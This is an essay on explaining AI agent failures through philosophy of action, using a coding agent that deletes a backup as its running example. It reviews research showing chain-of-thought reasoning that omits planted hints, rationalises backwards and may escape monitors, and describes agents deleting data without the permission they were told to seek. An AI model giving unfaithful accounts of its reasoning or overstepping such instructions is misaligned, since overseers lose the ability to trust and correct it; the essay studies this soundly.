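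Davidson's version of the causal claim wouldn't be enough for the developer either. He holds that one event causes another regardless of how we describe them. She might establish that the agent's reading of the directory listing caused the deletion and still not know which feature of the listing mattered. Stueber makes a general objection along these lines. Scientists want to know why a particular ulcer occurred, but also why the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause ulcers in stomach acid. The developer needs the second kind of answer. If the agent deleted the backup because the listing gave no sign that the data was irreplaceable, a clear warning should protect the database too. If it did so because the directory's name contained the word "old", the warning may make no difference to a table called "old_customers".

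## The reasons agents give for their own actions

The developer could ask the agent whether the word "old" made it delete the backup, but she may not need to, because most agents write out some reasoning before they act. The network processes this chain of thought while computing the command, so a reason written there may be part of what caused the deletion. An answer given after the deletion can't have caused it. The answer could still be accurate, since later positions in the text can draw on activations from earlier ones, but the model could also infer a plausible reason from the record, as an outsider might.

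### People who explain themselves

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report something similar in people in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

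Nisbett and Wilson think that people who answer such questions judge what would plausibly have caused a decision like theirs, rather than remembering how they decided. The weave of a stocking is a plausible cause, but its place on a table is not. If they are right, an outsider should be able to explain the decision equally well. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would influence someone. For ratings of intelligence, the correlation with the actual effects was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were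 almost unrelated to the actual effects, and the outsiders did no better. Critics have disputed the study's statistics.

The stockings study has weaknesses too. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that such studies test whether people know what caused their decision process, when the proper object of introspection is the process itself. To put the objection in Davidson's terms, a shopper wanted to pick the best pair and believed that this pair was the best. That may well be why she picked it, since she presumably had no pro attitude toward things on the right. Position explains why she had the belief, which is a separate question. But if she thought of the weave only when the interviewer asked, she sincerely gave a reason she had not acted on.

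### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers test chains of thought in much the same way, by planting an influence and checking whether the model reports it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks the same question with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct. If the model switches to that answer, Young infers that the hint influenced it and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

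Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. When further training made a model use hints more often, the model mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public and collected 10,276 switched answers. The share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. On a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young attributes the gap with Anthropic's result to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment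 and possible updates to the model. The scoring method alone makes a considerable difference, since two ways of judging the same switched answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. None of these rates can be applied to a coding agent, but they all show that a chain of thought can omit something that changed the answer.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its content. They acknowledged a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time. This is a little worrying for agents, because an agent's record is full of its own earlier decisions.

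Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords. References to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, although a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a developer who reads only an agent's closing summary will miss influences that its chain of thought mentions.

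### Influences that arrive through tools

In these tests, the hint is part of the question. Agents, however, get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) examined whether this makes a difference. In one scenario, a county board is to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives information about a person's political leanings. The researchers put this information either in the user's message or in a tool result, and gave it either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

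Gema and colleagues also applied a stricter test than whether a model mentioned the cue. They counted how many of the answers that matched the preference came with a stated decision to tailor them, because a model can note someone's politics once and then argue for that side throughout without writing that it has decided to tailor its answer. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Some answers may have matched the preference by chance, so part of the gap could exist because cues from tools influenced the answers less, rather than because the models disclosed that influence less often.

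The disk agent learned about the directory only through a tool, and it had to infer the contents from names and sizes. If its chain of thought does not mention the word "old", that is weak evidence that the word made no difference.

Omissions also occur without any planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions and found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. Sometimes a model works out its reasoning from the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude being asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one in its activations. When the user gave a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes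 worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so the missing calculation is less certain than the backward reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore appear before the answer and still be an argument for a conclusion that something else suggested.

### Explanations given afterwards

The same research includes a clear case of a mistaken explanation after the fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that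 the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. Nisbett and Wilson's participants likewise drew on explanations from their culture.

Claude was wrong about how it found the sum, but it may have been right about why it wrote "95". If it has reasons at all, it presumably wanted to give the right answer and believed that the answer was 95. Similarly, an agent might be right that it deleted a directory because it believed the files were leftovers, but wrong about how it came to believe that.

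To find out whether explanations carry any useful information, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far they help someone predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

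(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the score would be 30%. Across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, explanations improved predictions for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. Scores fell short of 100% partly because models can give different answers to the same question. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have scored only 77.8%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can also vary between runs on the same input, so a single run cannot establish whether they are faithful.

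Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The first choice fits both the stated principle and a preference for sparing the women, but the second choice counts against the principle.

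Mayne and colleagues also ran a version of the outsider test, replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Google's Gemma 3 models scored 35.0% and 33.2%. So an outsider can supply most of what makes these explanations useful. Mayne and colleagues read the remaining advantage as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. Some of it may come from the reasoning that most of these models write before they answer, which the outsider had not seen. But the Gemma models write no such reasoning, and their own explanations still had a small advantage.

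### Training models to predict themselves

If a model's own explanations are only somewhat better than an outsider's, training might improve them. Karvonen and colleagues used their CHIVE experiments for this, since these had already measured how thousands of prompt edits changed what models did. After a model responded, they asked it a yes-or-no follow-up question, such as whether it would have described the function's range differently if the parameters had been called "a" and "b". They used the measured result as the correct answer for training.

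The two models they trained improved on behaviours they had not seen in training, including some from a new source of conversations. They also became much better at saying whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although their training included none. Earlier training on planted hints had carried over much less well. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints and 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

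Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models predict themselves by looking inward, and each question already specifies the cause to consider. In another CHIVE case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". It kept to comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". An investigator who suspects the word "hooked" can ask about it, or just change it and rerun the model. A model would be more useful if it could name a cause nobody had suspected. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to produce such open-ended explanations, but the results were weaker and mixed.

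### When a stated reason is evidence

Despite these findings, AI laboratories rely on the chain of thought to oversee agents, partly because checking an agent's actions directly takes a lot of resources. They have no agreed way to measure its faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without mirroring the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that overseers worry about. That seems right, but the correlation may be weakest where agents do most of their work. When Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to a preference, access to the chain of thought detectably helped it only when the cue had been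 in the user's message.

Suppose that before deleting a directory, the agent wrote that it seemed to hold old build files. This is fairly good evidence that the agent believed it did, because the sentence came first and the command follows from it. The developer can test whether the belief affected the action by changing the sentence to say that the directory seems to hold the only backup, then restarting the agent from that point. If the agent now leaves the directory alone, the command depended on what it had written. If it deletes the directory anyway, the stated reason probably had no effect on the command. Researchers have run tests of this kind on Claude models by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. Young reports that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

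Even a successful test doesn't show why the agent wrote the sentence. The word "old" in the directory's name may have prompted it, much as a pair of stockings seemed the best because it was on the right. To check that, the developer has to go back to a point before the agent wrote its reasoning, rename the directory, and let the agent write its reasoning again.

If the agent wrote nothing about the directory beforehand and says only afterwards that it thought the files were leftovers, its explanation is a hypothesis she could have formed herself from the file listing, and she has to test it like any other.

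## Habits and slips

An agent that deletes files and later says it thought they were leftovers may never have had that thought. Suppose it encountered thousands of full disks in training, and deleting the largest old directory nearly always got the build running again. It might now write a delete command whenever it reads a disk-full error, regardless of what it would say about the directory if asked. People often act in roughly this way, and it isn't clear that Davidson's account covers such actions.

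### Reasons that people supply for their habits

Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, describes a man who grinds beans and makes coffee first thing every morning. At first, he wanted coffee and knew he had to grind the beans to make it. After enough mornings, walking into the kitchen sets off the whole sequence. If asked why he is grinding beans, he will still say he wanted coffee. Carruthers thinks this explanation is false, because the man had no goal of making coffee in mind, even unconsciously. People notice such habits only when something goes wrong, as when someone goes into the bathroom for nail scissors on a gloomy afternoon, switches on the light and finds himself brushing his teeth.

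Carruthers blames the capacity that people use to interpret one another. It automatically explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, and people apply it to themselves as readily as to others. (He says the same about very fast skilled actions, such as returning a tennis serve, and about actions that urgent emotions cause.)

Mazar and Wood, in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, looked for this error in an online experiment on helping, with 809 adults, and in a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. In both, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but people's explanations emphasised the inner states. The coffee drinkers said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit, according to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*. The researchers then recorded the students' tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours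 for a week. They write in BusinessMirror's *To break unhealthy habits stop obsessing over willpower* (2022) that the students were somewhat more likely to drink coffee when tired, but that habit was an equally strong influence.

Participants still made the error when they were rewarded for accuracy, and they also made it when judging other people. An investigator could easily make it when explaining an agent's behaviour. But the results support a weaker claim than Carruthers's, because tiredness had some influence, and the drinkers may still have wanted coffee even if habit predicted their coffee drinking well.

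If the reason is false, something else has to explain the action, and Pollard thinks the habit can. In *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), he says that such an explanation refers to a pattern of behaviour that someone regularly performs in characteristic circumstances and that has become automatic through repetition. For example, a driver misses her turning because she always goes straight on at that junction. In his earlier thesis, *Habits in action* (2002), Pollard also requires that the agent be able to intervene, which distinguishes a habit from a reflex or a heartbeat. A British driver who stays on the left after leaving the ferry at Calais can't excuse himself by saying that it was a habit, since he could have stopped himself.

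Pollard also argues that a habit is neither a belief nor a desire, so it can't be half of a primary reason. A person trying to stop biting his nails may believe that he shouldn't bite them and want not to, and still bite them. Translating his habit into a belief that he should bite them, or a desire to, would make his beliefs and desires contradict each other, when all he has is a habit he dislikes. Calling the habit a disposition doesn't help either. People are disposed to blink when something comes close to their eyes, but the disposition doesn't make blinking seem attractive to them.

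### How much of this can Davidson accept?

Alvin Goldman, who shares Davidson's view that reasons are causes, tried to explain habitual actions within that view. Pollard discusses Goldman's example of a man who often dials a number in Yonkers that begins 914 YO 5. One day he wants a number that begins 914 YO 8, but after "YO" he dials 5. Goldman suggests that the habit gave him a momentary want to dial 5, so he dialled each digit for a reason, although he had no reason to dial the whole number. Pollard replies that nothing except Goldman's theory suggests that this want existed. And even if it did, it would explain the 5 in the same way wherever it came from, so the habit would play no part in making the action rational.

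A language model writes a file path one token at a time, much as Goldman's man dials. An agent that has written one path many times might start a similar path and finish it as the familiar one. Crediting the agent with a momentary want for each token would not help us predict what it writes, because we could find such a want behind anything it wrote. The beliefs that Dennett's audience could attribute to a lectern are equally useless for prediction.

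A better reply is that a desire can cause an action without being in someone's mind at the time. Davidson allows standing states to be causes, and the man in the kitchen presumably still likes coffee. Whether his liking for it contributes to what he does depends on what he would do without it. If he would leave the grinder alone on the morning after he gave up coffee, his desire helped cause what he did on the earlier mornings, even if he hardly thought about it. But if he would grind the beans anyway, Carruthers is right about him.

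Amaya, in *Out of Habit*, makes a different argument, based on slips. In a slip, someone sets out to do one thing and, without changing his mind, does another, such as writing last year's date on a cheque in January. In Amaya's main example, the police officer Johannes Mehserle shot Oscar Grant dead on a station platform in Oakland, California, on 1 January 2009. Mehserle said he had meant to use his taser. The prosecution argued that he had killed Grant intentionally, and the court convicted him of manslaughter. Amaya relies on the court's account and grants that Mehserle's actual state of mind may have been somewhat different.

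On that account, Mehserle carried his gun on his right side and his taser on his left. He had practised for many hours with the gun and trained for about ten with the taser, in sessions where officers were not allowed to bring their guns. He warned Grant that he would use the taser, moved back as one must to use it, and pulled the trigger once, though police firearms training teaches officers to fire two or three times. His intention to use the taser therefore shaped much of what he did, unlike the want of Davidson's climber, which only made the climber nervous.

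Amaya also argues that Mehserle did not have a false belief that his taser was on the right. Beliefs combine with other beliefs and affect many kinds of behaviour. If Mehserle had believed this and decided to use his gun, he would have reached to the left for it. Slips, however, are isolated, and the wrong action is usually one the person has practised more than the right one. People also recognise a slip as soon as they notice it, without the evidence they would need to correct a false belief, because they already knew better.

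Amaya concludes that slips have a rational structure, though not the one Davidson describes. An officer who has always subdued suspects by drawing the weapon on his right will draw it again by default, unless a reason to do otherwise comes to mind in time. He knows where his taser is, but under pressure he doesn't recall this soon enough. His habit links his intention to his action, as a belief about means normally would, and Amaya thinks the history of training behind the habit is a kind of reason, though possibly a bad one.

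On this account, the intention still causes the action and helps to make sense of it, as Davidson held, but a habit replaces the belief. The training history doesn't seem to be the agent's reason, because it explains why he has the habit but isn't something he took into account. Mehserle had no primary reason, as Davidson defines it, for drawing his gun, so by that standard the slip is still a non-intentional failure. But Amaya is right that a slip is more than a random glitch, since someone who knew what Mehserle had practised could have predicted which wrong action he was likely to perform.

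Amaya also thinks new training or a physical barrier prevents such slips much better than a reminder given in advance. The officers' instructors had warned them about confusing the two weapons, but the warning did not prevent the shooting. For an agent, a harness that blocks deletion of the only copy of anything is equivalent to a barrier, while an instruction to be careful with backups is only a reminder.

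### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animal learning can test whether an action still depends on the value of its outcome. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless and see whether the animal carries on. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever, followed by a drug that made them ill. Back at the lever, these rats pressed much less than the others. But when Adams trained rats for much longer before making them ill, they went on pressing. The lever delivered no pellets during the test. This was essential, because a rat that received a pellet and found it disgusting could have learned on the spot to stop pressing.

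Wood and other colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in a cinema, where people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it.

A learning rule that computer scientists use shows how such behaviour can arise. An agent stores a value Q for each action. After each attempt, it moves that value part of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

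Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. Suppose an agent looks after a server and has learned that "restart" is worth 10 and "patch" is worth 6. Then restarting begins to destroy data, for a reward of −20. The agent still restarts, because 10 is more than 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of restarting falls to 10 + 0.1 × (−20 − 10) = 7. Since 7 is still more than 6, the agent restarts again, and the value falls to 7 + 0.1 × (−20 − 7) = 4.3, so it patches next time. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would restart fifteen times before it switched.

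Another agent might work out afresh what each action would lead to and how good that would be. If it knows that restarting now destroys data, it patches without first having to try a restart. Its choice depends on what it believes the outcome will be and how much it currently values that outcome, as Davidson's account requires. The choice of the agent with stored values depends only on a number that sums up its past. If we explained that agent's two harmful restarts by saying it thought restarting was safe, we would be inventing a belief.

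A deployed language model usually differs from both agents because its weights are fixed and it learns nothing between runs. Within a run, the model can read that the restart destroyed data and change course immediately. But if training left it with a strong tendency to restart, that tendency is just as strong on the next run. An agent could therefore correct itself quickly every time and still make the same mistake at the start of every new task, unless someone retrains it or the harness saves a note about what happened.

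Even within a run, a model may fit neither pattern. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network most language models use, on planning tasks based on rodent experiments. The network learned to adapt to new environments as it went, but not in the way either standard scheme describes. It stored intermediate results of its computations and used them when it had to decide. A learned agent might likewise work out some consequences afresh and rely on stored results for others, so it could respond to one change in value but not another.

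### Old answers to new questions

Researchers have come closest to testing language models for habits by changing a familiar problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. The idea goes back to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which McCoy and colleagues argued that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

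In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered well-known riddles so that they no longer contained a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday. The reader has to explain how, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and gave each question ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human participants answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles.

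This doesn't prove that the models answered out of habit. They may have mistakenly believed they were answering a riddle and looked for a trick because riddles have tricks, in which case a belief and a pro attitude would explain their answers. But another result counts against this explanation. The researchers tested whether each model had memorised a riddle by giving it the first 40% and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. It is hard to see why memorising that particular riddle would matter if the models had only misjudged what kind of question it was. It seems more likely that the opening words cued the answer to the original riddle.

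Models have also reproduced a familiar puzzle's solution after the puzzle was changed so that the solution no longer made sense. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they recited the stock solution or its reasoning. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports the same problem with 97 puzzles that the researchers had made trivial. Some wrong solutions matched the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. Other responses included pieces of the original solution but still reached the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't rule out the influence of a habit.

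In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to elementary-school problems lowered scores by more than 50% on average, and often by more than 60% for the best models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers consider whether the models might have mistaken the changes for typos. If so, the models had a reason to give the old answer, since a helpful person who spots an obvious typo answers the question the writer meant to ask. A test of habit has to rule this out, for example by stating that the wording is deliberate.

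The models in these experiments usually had the knowledge they needed. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which the destination is within walking distance but the errand, such as washing the car, requires the car to be there. Models averaged 40% on questions with such hidden physical constraints. They know that washing a car requires the car, but they give the usual advice about short distances. Amaya says much the same about Mehserle, who knew where his taser was but did not use that knowledge in time.

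In some cases researchers can identify the cue. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines models trained on a mixture of two reasoning styles, a direct one that goes straight to the answer and one that backtracks and checks itself. Which style a model used depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem. The researchers could also choose the style by fixing the first word of the model's reasoning, and it would be hard to see a word like "Okay" as a reason for choosing either style. On arithmetic with unusual rules, models mostly used the direct style by default, and making them begin with a word like "Okay" improved their performance by up to 60%. On factual questions, the backtracking style made them perform worse, but they tended to use it anyway.

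Familiar patterns can also override explicit instructions. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that could follow an unusual instruction but substituted a more conventional version of the problem. This matters more for agents than the riddles do, because developers' instructions are often unusual. For instance, most software tasks would not lead an agent to expect a rule against deleting anything in one particular folder.

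It is uncertain whether these results hold for an agent that reasons at length before it acts. Fascendini and colleagues did not let any of their nine models use extended reasoning, and asked only for an answer and a one-sentence explanation. *Recitation over Reasoning* found that long reasoning didn't seem to help, but it tested models from early 2025. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that prompting models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. Models also differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for tricks in most of the altered riddles, while each of the other eight models kept looking for them in more than a third of its answers.

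### What a devaluation test on an agent would involve

A devaluation test changes how much an action's usual result is worth while leaving the action and the result the same. These experiments instead change which answer is correct, so none of them is a devaluation test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes habitual behaviour in people as relatively insensitive to the value of goals, but its experiments test whether models use their abilities to pursue a goal.

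A small demonstration in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) comes nearer. The researchers had GPT-4o play an IT professional deciding how to spend the evening after work. They told it that the character valued self-direction at 0.9 and varied how much he valued pleasure. In 100 trials, he almost always went to the gym when pleasure was between 0.2 and 0.5, and still went 93% of the time at 0.6. These results don't show that he was indifferent to value, because the researchers never made the gym worthless. Self-direction outranked pleasure throughout, so a character who simply acted on his strongest value would have done the same.

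Another approach is to change the rule for earning a reward. In the Wisconsin card sorting task, a player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that a model made more errors by sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds. The researchers take the small number of other errors as a sign of strong focus on the task. Sticking to an old rule resembles a habit, but some of these errors may just show that the model had not yet detected the change from the feedback.

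To test the disk agent properly, the developer would have to make deleting the old build directories useless to the build, without letting the agent find this out by trial and error. She could move the directories to a separate disk and state this in the agent's instructions. In a separate run, she would ask the agent whether deleting one of them would make room for the build. If it says no, it understands the situation. She would then start a fresh run with the same instructions, let the build fail with the usual disk-full error, and see what the agent does first. An agent acting to free space for the build should look elsewhere. If, over many runs, it usually deletes one of the directories anyway, habit is a good explanation.

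The question about free space belongs in a separate run because it might remind the agent of what it would otherwise overlook. The separate run also helps distinguish a habit from a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can seem to lack a goal when it only lacks the ability to pursue it. Similarly, an agent that can't follow an explanation about separate disks would fail the devaluation test without having a habit. The developer could also reword the error message. If the agent deletes the directory only when the message has its usual wording, that wording is the cue.

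### Slips and lapses

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason collected hundreds of everyday slips and classified them. Norman's 1981 classification follows the stages that lead to an action. Some slips begin with an intention that is too vague, as when someone means to throw a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but throws it into the toilet, another open container. In others, which Norman called capture errors, the intention is fine but a familiar routine takes over, as when someone who has lately been playing cards counts photocopies "nine, ten, jack, queen, king". An intention can also fade, so that someone walks into a room and can't remember why. The right action can also come at the wrong moment or get mixed up with another, as when a speaker swaps the first sounds of two words.

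Reason distinguishes slips, which he regards as failures of attention, from lapses, which are failures of memory, and both from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. He thinks many slips happen because someone omits a check. A person on a familiar route can follow most of it by habit, but has to pay attention at the junction where today's route differs from the usual one. If they are thinking about something else at that moment, they go the usual way.

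The agent that decided to delete one directory and named the backup could have made a capture error. Suppose it had written the backup's path in dozens of commands that day, and the path of the directory it meant to delete began with the same words. The agent's decision gives the first half of the path, and the familiar ending follows. It needed to check the command where the two paths diverge. As in the Oakland case, the agent's intention explains why it wrote a delete command at all, and its practice explains why the command named this directory. Someone who calls the deletion a random error misses the second part. (Some errors really do vary at random from run to run, and they require a different explanation.)

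Lapses matter more as tasks become longer. A developer might tell an agent at the start to ask before deleting anything, and eighty steps later the agent might delete a directory without asking. If the harness dropped the instruction when it shortened the record, the network didn't receive it at that step, and nothing about the network needs explaining. But the instruction may still have been in the record, thousands of words back, without affecting the command. To test this, the developer can restart the agent from the step before the deletion and repeat the instruction there. If the agent now asks first, it failed to ask earlier because the instruction had lost its influence, not because the agent had rejected it.

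Arike and colleagues studied this kind of loss in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing objectives over a long task. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. The drift was associated with a growing tendency to follow patterns in the record of the task as it got longer. If an agent has deleted twenty directories without asking, its record contains twenty examples of doing so and only one instruction against it. The record can therefore act somewhat like training and produce something like a habit within a single run.

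A good explanation of any of these failures includes the cue that triggered the action, the history that linked the two, and the check that would have stopped the action. In the disk example, these three might be as follows.

| Failure | Cue | History | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: the agent deletes a directory although this no longer frees useful space | The usual disk-full error | Many training tasks in which deleting a large old directory let the build finish | Working out what the deletion would achieve now |
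| Slip: the agent decides to delete one directory and names the backup | The opening words that both paths share | Dozens of recent commands containing the backup's path | Comparing the command with the decision |
| Lapse: the agent deletes a directory without asking, although the developer told it to ask | A directory that looks like the last twenty | Twenty deletions without asking, earlier in the same run | Going back to the instruction before deleting |

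The developer can test each part of such an explanation. She can remove the cue by rewording the error message or renaming the directory. The history is harder to examine, because few people outside an AI company can search a model's training data, but the memorisation test that Fascendini and colleagues used needs only the model. To test whether a failed check explains the failure, she can add the check and see whether the failure stops. For example, the harness could show the agent the full path before each deletion and ask whether it meant that directory. This should prevent most slips, since an agent that had chosen a different directory only has to notice the difference. It would do little about the habit, because an agent that deletes large old directories whenever a disk is full did mean to delete this one and will probably say yes.

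## Emotion-like states as causes of failures

A person can act intentionally without acting for a reason. Suppose a woman who is furious with a former friend gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her. She does it deliberately and has never done it before, so it is neither a slip nor a habit. In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse argues that Davidson's account cannot explain such cases. She calls an action arational if the agent does it intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

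Hursthouse accepts that the woman wants to gouge out the eyes, but denies that a suitable belief goes with the want. A belief that damaging the photograph would hurt her friend would complete a primary reason, but it is absurd, and the woman almost certainly doesn't hold it. She could be trying to calm herself down, as some people kick things to let off steam, but usually she isn't trying to achieve anything. (If Hursthouse is right, "non-intentional failure" is a slightly awkward name for harm done this way, since no belief and pro attitude explains it and yet the agent acted intentionally.)

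Michael Smith replied in 1998 that the woman still has a desire and a belief. She wants to gouge out the eyes in the picture, and she believes that moving the scissors like this is a way of doing it. Davidson similarly remarked that people who act "for no reason" only lack a *further* reason. Smith's reply keeps her action within Davidson's account, but her anger explains why she attacked a photograph, and her belief about how to use scissors adds little to that explanation. Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, reject the reply and argue that a belief and a desire are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an emotional action. Davidson could concede that they aren't sufficient, since people often want something, know how to get it and do nothing. Pacherie, in *The Role of Emotions in the Explanation of Action*, suggests that defenders of belief-desire models said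 so little about emotions because they set out to explain what makes actions rational and took emotional actions to fall outside that task.

Panic is harder for Smith to explain. A man who bolts from a smoke-filled room will say that he wanted to get out and thought the door was the quickest way. Carruthers would say that the man, like the coffee drinker, supplied a goal for something his fear had set off directly. If the man would have run at the door even knowing it was locked, his fear bypassed his beliefs, but if he would have gone for the window instead, his fear worked through them. Fear can also leave someone's reasons in place but change how much weight they carry, or stop some of them from coming to mind.

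### Finding emotion vectors

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for states in a language model that could play a similar part. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels the emotion. The stories could not use the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers then recorded the model's activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If *a*ₑ is the average over all the stories for emotion *e*, and *ā* is the average across emotions, the vector for that emotion is

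vₑ = aₑ − ā

They also recorded activations on dialogues without emotional content, and removed from each vector the main directions in which those activations varied. This made the vectors less likely to reflect general features of text. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector is active at any token, or use it to steer the model.

A vector derived from stories about frightened people might only detect the kind of words those stories contain. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user feels great after taking some Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which can kill. The dose made no clear difference to the "terrified" vector's activity in the network's early layers, where processing begins. In later layers, which combine the number with the rest of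 the message, the vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the Assistant's reply. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger and not the user's mood.

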